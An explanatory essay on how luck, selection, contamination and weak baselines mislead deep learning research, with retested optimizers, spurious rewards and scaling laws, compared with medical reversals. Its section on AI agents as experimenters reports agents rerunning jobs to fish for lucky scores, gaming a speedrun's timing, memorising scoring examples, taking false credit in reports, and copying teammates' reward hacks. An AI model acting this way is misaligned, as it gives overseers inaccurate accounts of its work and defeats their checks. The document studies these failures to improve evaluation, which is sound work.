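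Luck matters most for small effects. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from some training on artificial data before it is trained on ordinary text. At 3 billion weights, all three seeds produced large gains on two benchmarks. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown slight harm or a benefit.

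The problem gets worse when a team tries many variants and reports the best. Take twenty variants that are all exactly as good as the baseline, with scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Let Φ(*z*) be the chance that one run scores less than *z* standard deviations above the average. The chance that all twenty do is Φ(*z*)²⁰, which is one half when:

Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.966, so *z* ≈ 1.82

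Since 1.82 × 0.5 is 0.91, the winner has an even chance of scoring at least 0.9 points above its true level. The average lead is about the same, and it grows with the number of variants:

| Equally good variants, one run each | Winner's average lead from luck | Chance that the winner beats one baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 83% |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 95% |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 99% |

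The last column follows from symmetry. If twenty variants and one baseline are all equally good, each of the 21 runs is equally likely to come top, so some variant beats the baseline 20 times in 21, or about 95 per cent of the time. A search that produces a winner this often when there is nothing to find provides almost no evidence that the winner is better. In a typical medical trial, the chance of finding an effect when there is none is 5 per cent.

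Picking the highest score can still be sensible. If the variants' true quality varies as much as luck does, the winner of twenty will lead the average variant by about 1.3 points. On average, half of that lead is real, because the correlation *r* in the formula for regression to the mean is 0.5 in this case. The team has probably found a good variant, but the winning score exaggerates how good it is. A second round of training with new seeds would give a fair estimate.

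Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured something similar in programs that AI agents wrote to test research ideas. They compared programs chosen for their high scores with new programs built on the same ideas. Across 31 classification tasks, the chosen programs scored about 0.4 points higher, which suggests that part of their success came from the particular program rather than the idea. The estimate is fragile, because leaving out a single task could cut it by half or more.

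Karpathy's automatic program, which keeps every edit that improves the score, makes this kind of selection all night. If a hundred edits in a row do nothing except reshuffle the luck, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of useless edits it keeps is:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

Karpathy described the adjustments his agents found as real, and many were ordinary changes to settings. But *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that some changed the random seed, which cannot improve a method.

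Checking whether an improvement exceeds the noise between seeds takes little compute when the runs are short. The program in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first trains an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure that noise. It then retrains the top few candidates with seeds not used to select them, and counts an improvement only if it clearly exceeds the noise.

Researchers can also select on one half of the data and test on the other. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this with attention heads, small components of a language model. Huang switched off each of the model's 144 heads in turn, picked the five whose removal most hurt performance on a copying task, and tested them on new examples. Removing them still hurt performance far more than removing randomly chosen heads, so selection had not created the effect. The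 evidence that these heads mattered especially for copying was suggestive at first (*p* = 0.078), but it weakened in a larger test that Huang had committed to in advance (*p* = 0.274).

### Old test sets and leaked answers

Selecting methods by their test scores can also make a test set less reliable. Any set of questions suits some methods by chance, and researchers favour those methods each time they use the scores to decide what to keep. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* lists the training data mixture, the hyperparameters and even which model version to release among the decisions developers base on benchmark scores.

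ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was an obvious place to look for this damage, because researchers had used the same test photographs for years. In 2019 Recht, Rahimi's co-author in the alchemy dispute, and several colleagues published *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. The models scored lower on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old ones generally still did better.

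The newest models kept their lead on the new photographs. They should have lost most of it if years of selection had merely fitted models to the old ones, so the field's trial and error had found methods that were better at recognising such images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder. The result gives more reason to trust a test's ranking of two models than its estimate of how accurate either will be on somebody else's pictures.

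Language models have a more direct problem, *contamination*, in which test questions or answers get into the training data. Developers can train on test questions without intending to, because they collect much of their data from the web, and people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets soon after release. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output.

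*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and found signs of contamination in 13.8 per cent. Reddy estimated that contamination raised scores by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject. The audit covered GPT-4o and other models that were already old by then.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a later paper, covers 20 benchmarks and base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Some of the models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the leaked questions earned no credit, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. That correction may be too harsh, since a model might have solved some of the questions without having seen them. But reciting a whole question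 is strong evidence of a leak, and the change in ranking is a more serious problem than the one Recht found with ImageNet.

Contamination does less damage to a controlled comparison. If a team trains two versions of a network on the same data, including the same leaked test answers, the difference between their scores may still be informative, though it can mislead if the change being tested makes a network better at memorising. Comparisons between different companies' models lack this safeguard because each company trains on its own data.

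### Runs too large to repeat

A fair comparison becomes expensive as models grow. Hugging Face's main training run for SmolLM3 took 276,480 processor-hours. Testing one change at full size with three seeds would have taken six runs, three with the change and three without, or about 1.7 million processor-hours. SmolLM3 is small by the standards of the leading companies, which generally can't afford to retrain their largest models to see what one change did.

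Researchers therefore repeat the runs that need little compute and hope that the results carry over to larger ones. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) calls retraining every design at every size with several seeds computationally prohibitive, so it repeats only a small version, with three runs for each of four designs. Three runs are better than one, but the estimate is still rough, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for each design's average extends about two and a half standard deviations either way.

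Researchers also take it partly on faith that a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Hugging Face's final model had three times as many weights as the network in most of its design trials, and trained on about 240 times as much text. Apart from the rules for the learning rate, there is little theory to predict whether results from such trials will hold at the larger scale.

Single runs at several model sizes can partly replace repeated seeds. A useless change has about a 1 in 2 chance of looking helpful in one comparison, but only about a 1 in 32 chance of looking helpful in all of five independent ones. If a change helps at five sizes in a row, luck is an unlikely explanation, and a steady gain gives some reason to expect the same at the next size. Runs at smaller sizes would not reveal a problem that begins only in the largest model.

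When a company's new flagship model is better than the last, outsiders can't tell how much each of the many changes contributed, and often the company can't either. Premise 3 is close to true on this point. It is easier to check whether the whole model is better, because people can give both models the same new tasks.

### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents now run a growing share of these experiments. In November 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Agents could make the field's comparisons more careful by running the repeated trials that people find tedious, but they can also search for lucky results faster than any person.

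In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a new training method. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At a similar training time, it achieved only 15 per cent. Fable's method did not help.

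Neither agent's write-up gave a fair picture of its work. When the agents made no progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable's own notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a network). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating or confusion. A reader who had only the write-ups would have thought the agents had succeeded, and Epoch's researchers had to go through the work themselves to find out that they hadn't.

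An agent can also overstate a real improvement. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the task was to train a small image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable appeared to cut the time of the best known program by 22.0 per cent. After auditors removed the illegitimate tricks and reran the solution 200 times, the improvement was 7.6 per cent. It came mainly from starting training with smaller images, an established technique that nobody had used in this contest.

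The tricks included moving work outside the timed period and resubmitting the same program in the hope of getting a faster machine, which the agent called a "machine-lottery strategy". In another run, the agent found no real speed-up, but in its final report it took credit for components that were already in the program it had started from.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two agents the same task, to write a program that analyses recordings of Quran recitation. In every run, one agent kept to general solutions even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples used for scoring. Only data that the agents had never seen could reveal the difference in quality between their programs.

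Cheating by a model can make even a careful measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long the tasks take people. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

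Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent can adopt a method that only seemed to work for another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing a program to output the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

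Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Other agents could read a shared record that labelled their teammates' work as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not fully stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

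Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time, so the comparisons are good evidence that the accepted cheat caused the copying. However, most of the experiments used a single model, and not every model copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were also short programming problems rather than training experiments, so the rates may be quite different in real research.

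The copying resembles the spread of remedies in Tanaka and colleagues' model. It also means that agents' results, like the ten doctors' records, may not be independent, because agents that have read the same record may all be repeating the same mistake.

A warning from an honest agent helped most if it came early. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent when it did. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, since agents cannot write their programs to fit tests they cannot see.

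## Deep learning practices that failed a fair comparison

Chance, selection and leaked answers can make a useless method look good even to researchers who run controlled comparisons. Several groups have therefore retested popular methods under fairer conditions, and many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. These results are the field's closest counterparts to medical reversals.

### Faster optimizers and a weak baseline

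An *optimizer* is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. For years the standard optimizer for language models has been AdamW, a version of Adam. It gives each weight its own step size based on that weight's recent slopes. Training is expensive, so a faster optimizer could save a lot of money. Researchers have proposed many, often claiming that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but few companies have adopted them.

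Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Their results first appeared in 2025. They measured speed as a ratio:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss ÷ tokens the new optimizer needs

Many of the earlier papers ran AdamW with settings from OpenAI's 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made AdamW train a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in that recipe. So inventors who tuned their own optimizer but copied the settings for AdamW could have reported a twofold speedup for a method that was no better.

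A poor setting matters this much because the loss falls very slowly as computing grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give a rule for small differences:

relative change in computing ≈ relative change in loss ÷ α

For language models, α can be as low as 0.05. Lowering the loss by 2 per cent then takes about 40 per cent more computing (0.02 ÷ 0.05). A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore produce a large apparent speedup.

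Using the same settings for every optimizer would not be fair either. For example, weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a rival, Lion. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went through the settings again until nothing helped.

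After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, were nearly that fast on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion. At that size, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 67.15 per cent for the one trained with AdamW. These optimizers also need up to about 10 per cent more computing per step, even in a good implementation, so a gain of 1.1 times in tokens could almost disappear in practice.

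Sophia, one of the retested optimizers, shows how hard a fair comparison can be. Its inventors claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, whose learning rate they had tuned. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. Wen and colleagues used properly shuffled text and found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than 0.5 billion weights.

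The retest may have underestimated the best optimizers. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 0.19 to 1.4 billion weights. They adjusted the learning rate to the size of the network with rules like those that Simon and colleagues describe. When they used the wrong rules, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew. For the retest, Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones. They checked the AdamW prediction with a full search and found it almost perfect. If the predicted settings suited Muon less well, the comparison favoured AdamW.

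It is therefore unclear whether the best optimizers save closer to 9 or 29 per cent of the training tokens in models with around a billion weights. Either saving is less than a twofold speedup would give, but these optimizers still have some use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Researchers copied the 2020 learning rate for about five years, and that practice clearly failed. It misled them about new optimizers, and anyone who trained a small model with that rate may have wasted up to half of the computing.

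### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning improves a trained model by rewarding some of its answers. In mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that match the answer key and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. A higher score afterwards would seem to show that the model learned from the rewards.

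In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the correct rewards with worse ones. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, and measured its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
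| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss works like a sham operation in surgery, and nearly three-quarters of the gain remained with it.

The same random and wrong rewards did little for Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two methods published only a few months earlier, one that rewarded the majority answer and one that trained on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models and mostly failed on others. Many researchers had tested their methods only or mainly on Qwen, so they could not tell whether an improvement came from a good reward or from something specific to Qwen.

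Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers did this, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. After training, more than 90 per cent of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, the total score would have changed as follows:

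before: 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4

after: 0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 = 57.6

That is a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer had used code, the gain would have been only 11.5 points, so the switch to code can explain at most about half of the 21.4 points.

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could strengthen such a habit. The training method stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. A token at 0.9 would have an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because no probability exceeds 1. The method therefore blocks increases for unlikely tokens more often than for likely ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

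Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test questions instead. They gave Qwen and Llama the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, and Llama completed 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark released after Qwen, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged it.

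This is good evidence that correct rewards can teach a model something, but it does not prove that leaked answers explain the whole effect, because a habit that helps with long arithmetic may not help with competition mathematics. On a newer benchmark, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found small gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The paper suggests that the model had learned to present its answers in the right format, since memorised answers would not explain gains on new questions.

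Two papers from October 2026 show that the matter is still unsettled. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The effect differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that the prompt can draw out an ability the model already had, and that training with random rewards then makes that ability easier to use. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three rival explanations and calls the question open. One objection to the account by Shao and colleagues is that the bias towards likely tokens may be too small to matter, and random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family. But the rival studies agree that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

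### Starting scores that were too low

Random rewards looked surprisingly effective partly because the starting score was low. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3 per cent for the same untrained model with settings that suited it. Random rewards had raised the score to about 70.8 per cent, only 6.5 points above this higher start, while correct rewards had raised it to 14.2 points above. These figures are rough because the two teams scored the models differently, but they make correct rewards look about twice as useful as random ones.

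Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they examined, including the one on random rewards. The papers reported lower scores for the starting models than the official releases or standardised tests did. Some trained models were worse than their starting model once the starting model was scored properly. The causes included a prompt in the wrong format, a program that failed to recognise correct answers, and a length limit that cut answers short. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cope with such a test, but fixing the test would give the same improvement without any training.

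Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models under equal conditions. One of their tests was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points, and repeating the test with new random seeds often changed the score by more than that. Running the same model on different computers could change its score by up to 8 points. They therefore averaged ten runs for each model.

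The Open-RS developers had reported that reinforcement learning improved their small models by 10 to 15 per cent. In the retest, the first of these models scored 28.9 per cent on the 2024 problems, compared with 28.7 for the model it started from. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0 per cent, which is 8.3 points above the starting model. That lead is about three times the uncertainty in the difference, and DeepScaleR kept a similar lead on the 2025 problems. So most of the claims about small models of this kind failed, but the method worked in at least one case.

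Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not been trained on a stronger model's solutions. Several of them improved significantly, although most still scored below the company's own instruction-tuned versions. One exception, Open-Reasoner-Zero, beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of the six benchmarks.

The length of training may explain some of these mixed results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mainly taught the model to format its answers. After another 2,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even under lenient scoring that ignored the format. The original model could already solve all 29 problems that the training fixed if it had 64 tries, so reinforcement learning had made it more reliable at them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a method that needs much less compute can produce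 such gains without reinforcement learning.

### A model that improved without training

Researchers who want to know whether a model has learned something new often look for problems that it can solve only after training. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, checked this measure by applying it twice to the same untrained model, with 128 tries at each AIME problem in each round. In the second round, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems that it had never solved in the first.

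Each of the seven was a single lucky answer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 400 tries on average. Its chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries is:

1 − (1 − 1/400)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.27

A problem that it misses in the first round therefore has about a 27 per cent chance of appearing "newly solved" in the second.

Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains in that comparison. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the check across 110 pairs of rounds, false gains still appeared for 5.8 per cent of the unsolved problems. They then combined eleven rounds of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 tries per problem, and tested whether each trained model did significantly better than this baseline.

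They used this test on three methods in which a model trains on its own answers, and on *distillation*, in which it trains on solutions from a stronger model. Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems the untrained model had solved at most five times, while the three kinds of self-training improved results on 0 to 2. On the ten problems the model had never solved, the data were too weak to show a difference.

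Training also made the model fail some problems it had been able to solve. In a larger set of 1,163 problems near the limit of its ability, distillation and self-training each caused 88 to 106 such losses, while chance alone would have produced about 8. A higher average score can hide these losses, just as a doctor's good recovery rate can hide deaths caused by the treatment.

### Small batches and gradient accumulation

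The *batch size* is the number of examples whose slopes the optimizer averages before it changes the weights. Practitioners long believed that small batches make the training of language models unstable, and they had often seen the loss jump around when they tried them. If their computer's memory was too small for a large batch, they used *gradient accumulation*, which meant computing the slopes for several small batches and adding them up before changing the weights.

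Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, traced the trouble to one setting of Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *v* of the squared slopes and divides its steps by the square root of *v*:

new *v* = β₂ × old *v* + (1 − β₂) × slope²

With the common value β₂ = 0.95, the influence of a slope on this average halves after about 13.5 steps. At a batch size of 512, those steps cover about 6,900 examples. At a batch size of 1, they cover only 13 or 14, so the average becomes very noisy. To keep the same memory in terms of examples, β₂ must change with the batch size:

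new β₂ = old β₂^(new batch size ÷ old batch size)

Reducing the batch size from 512 to 1 changes the setting from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. With this correction, Marek and colleagues trained models stably at a batch size of one. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, and the difference disappeared. The earlier failures with small batches were real, but they came from leaving this setting unchanged.

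Marek and colleagues tuned each optimizer's learning rate for a model with 124 million weights and found that Adam did as well with a batch size of 1 as with 512. With 1.3 billion weights, the smallest batch did better, and even plain gradient descent matched AdamW. The comparison on the larger model is less convincing because it used AdamW with the same 2020 settings that Wen and colleagues found to be poor for small models. The safer conclusion is that small batches are about as good as large ones.

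Gradient accumulation wastes memory and brings no benefit on a single processor. Marek and colleagues still recommend it when several copies of a model train on separate devices, because exchanging gradients after every small batch would take too long. The companies with the largest clusters were right to use large batches, but many smaller users seem to have copied the practice even though it made sense only on such clusters.

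### Threats and tips

Many chatbot users believe that a model answers better if they promise it a tip or threaten it. In 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when threatened. Researchers at the Wharton School, including Lennart Meincke and Ethan Mollick, tested the idea that year on benchmarks of difficult questions. They asked each question many times with and without the threat or the tip. Neither threats nor tips made a significant difference overall. Accuracy on individual questions could rise or fall by tens of percentage points, but nobody could predict which way.

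Regression to the mean probably helped spread the belief that threatening a model improves its answers. People seldom threaten a model that has just given a good answer. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a user who gets a wrong answer starts a new conversation and adds a threat. Even if the threat does nothing, the new answer will be right 70 per cent of the time, so the user will usually see an improvement.

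Prompts can still change scores a great deal for reasons unrelated to their content. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team that tested random rewards, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default. That is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards, and it required no training. Someone who saw such a gain after adding the promise of a tip to the default prompt would have had what looked like strong evidence that the tip worked, but only for one model on one benchmark.

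Threats and offers of tips in prompts were useless, but they added little more than a few words. The belief that they helped had been widespread for only about two years before this test.

### The scaling law of 2020

The most expensive mistake concerned the size of language models. The computing needed to train one is roughly:

computing = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

With a fixed amount of computing, a company can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used many smaller training runs to estimate the best balance. According to their scaling law, a company with ten times as much computing should make its model about 5.5 times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much text.

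The leading laboratories built their models accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and trained on about as much text. Each new model was better than the smaller ones before it, which seemed to confirm the law, but larger models trained with more computing would have improved even if the law divided the computing badly.

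In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that a model's weights and its training text should grow in equal proportion. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per weight, which Wen and colleagues still used as their standard. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computing as training Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on nearly all benchmarks.

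The formula gives an idea of the waste. GPT-3 needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. If *N* is the number of weights and the model trains on 20*N* tokens, the same computing allows:

6 × *N* × 20*N* = 3.15 × 10²³, so *N* ≈ 51 billion

OpenAI could therefore have used the same amount of computing to train a model with 51 billion weights on about a trillion tokens. By the 2022 law, that model would have been better than GPT-3, and it would have needed less than a third as much computing for each answer.

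Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 law was wrong because of the learning rate. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of training, and Kaplan's team had judged some shorter runs before it had come down. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 law, corrected its possible errors one at a time, and found that three mattered. Kaplan's team had left out the computation used by the network's last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. Correcting these errors brought the result close to the 2022 law that Hoffmann's team had proposed. Lowering the learning rate fully in the shorter runs, the correction that team's explanation called for, made little difference.

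Researchers followed the 2020 law for about two years. This wasted computing but didn't obviously harm the models' users, since GPT-3 was still the best language model of its time. Even the corrected law covers only how to get the best model for a given training budget. Companies that expect heavy use often prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Hugging Face, for example, trained SmolLM3 on more than 3,600 tokens per weight.

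### Earlier audits and the methods that survived

Researchers were finding weak baselines well before these cases. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020) cites evidence that older methods in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, could outperform newer ones when trained equally well. In 2021 a team at Google retested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. An audit of optimizers the same year traced most of the claimed speedups to unequal tuning. Wen and colleagues found the same thing four years later, so the field had not fixed the problem after learning of it.

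Some methods have held up much better. Adam was introduced in 2014, and after a decade of competition its descendant AdamW is still close to the best when tuned properly. The better new optimizers have a smaller advantage over AdamW than their inventors claimed, but Wen and Qiu both found an advantage. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions also worked in Hochlehnert's and Xu's tests. In Hochlehnert's retest, OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 26.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.3 for its starting model. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards improved Qwen on problems that it could not have seen. Batch normalization also remained in use after its original explanation failed.

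These errors were very short-lived compared with the medical ones:

| Practice | How long it lasted | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Following the 2020 scaling law | About 2 years | Oversized models |
| Using GPT-3's learning rate for small baseline models | About 5 years | False speedups, wasted computing |
| Laying babies on their fronts | 45 years | Thousands of deaths |
| Treating syphilis with mercury | Over 400 years | Widespread poisoning |
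| Bleeding for fevers and other illnesses | Over 2,000 years | Deaths and weakened patients |

The comparison makes deep learning look too good because the field is so young. Neural networks became popular again only around 2012, so no modern practice could have lasted fifty years before failing. The table also leaves out mistakes that nobody has found yet, so it underestimates how long mistakes typically last.

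It is fairer to judge how long a mistake lasts against the time needed to test it. Hugging Face's trial runs took about a day and a half each, so testing GPT-3's learning rate on an even smaller model would have taken little time or compute. Yet the copied setting remained a common baseline for five years. The scaling law was much harder to check, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained hundreds of models to correct it. A mistake that appears only in the largest models could last longer still, because few companies can afford to train such a model twice.

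## When the measured sign improves and the outcome does not

Researchers retested optimizers and rewards to check whether a method really improved a score. But even a real improvement can mislead people if the score is only a sign of what they care about. Doctors have long used *surrogate outcomes*, which are quick, measurable signs used in place of the outcome that matters. Rush bled his patients until he had subdued the pulse, and Potter's generation gave mercury until the patient salivated. The treatments did cause these signs, but the signs didn't mean that the patient had recovered.

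### When a sign can stand in for the outcome

Doctors use surrogate outcomes because the real ones are often rare or slow to appear. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, they may have to follow thousands of patients for years, while a blood test can show within weeks whether the drug lowers cholesterol. If the surrogate predicts the real outcome well, patients get a useful drug sooner.

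A sign can predict the outcome and still be a bad surrogate. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smokers tend to have both, but nobody prevents cancer by scrubbing their fingers. The statistician Ross Prentice therefore proposed a much stricter condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once we know how the sign has developed in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

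P(outcome | sign, treatment) = P(outcome | sign)

This means the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the sign. If it does, a treatment that leaves the sign unchanged can't affect the outcome, and researchers can use the sign to test whether the treatment has any effect on the outcome.

The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) lists four ways in which a surrogate can fail. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack, used as a surrogate for death, can illustrate all four. The beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, so removing them saves nobody. They may cause some deaths, while most deaths have other causes that the drug doesn't affect. A drug may save lives without affecting the beats, so it wrongly looks useless. Or a drug may remove the beats but kill patients in some other way.

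Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 patients with extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 20 of every 1,000 without them, and that a drug removes the extra beats completely. If the beats cause the additional deaths, the drug should reduce deaths from 40 to 20. If it also kills 50 patients who would otherwise have lived, 70 die. If it kills those 50 and the beats were harmless, 90 die. A doctor who looks only at the heartbeat sees a complete success in all three cases.

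*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, calls Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice. To check the condition, researchers need data on the real outcome, which they had hoped to avoid collecting. A successful check on one drug also doesn't show that the condition holds for the next, because the new drug may affect the body in other ways.

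### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they could reasonably hope that the drugs would also prevent the deaths.

In 1982, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study that gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo. According to the registry record reproduced by Veeva, one aim was to find a drug that could safely reduce the extra beats for a year. The study was too small to show an effect on deaths.

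A rule of thumb gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference:

patients per group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' death rates and *d* is the difference between those rates. The death rates in the main trial were 8.3 and 3.5 per cent, so *p* is about 0.059 and *d* is about 0.048. With these values, each group needs nearly 400 patients. If the pilot study divided its patients evenly, it had 100 in each group.

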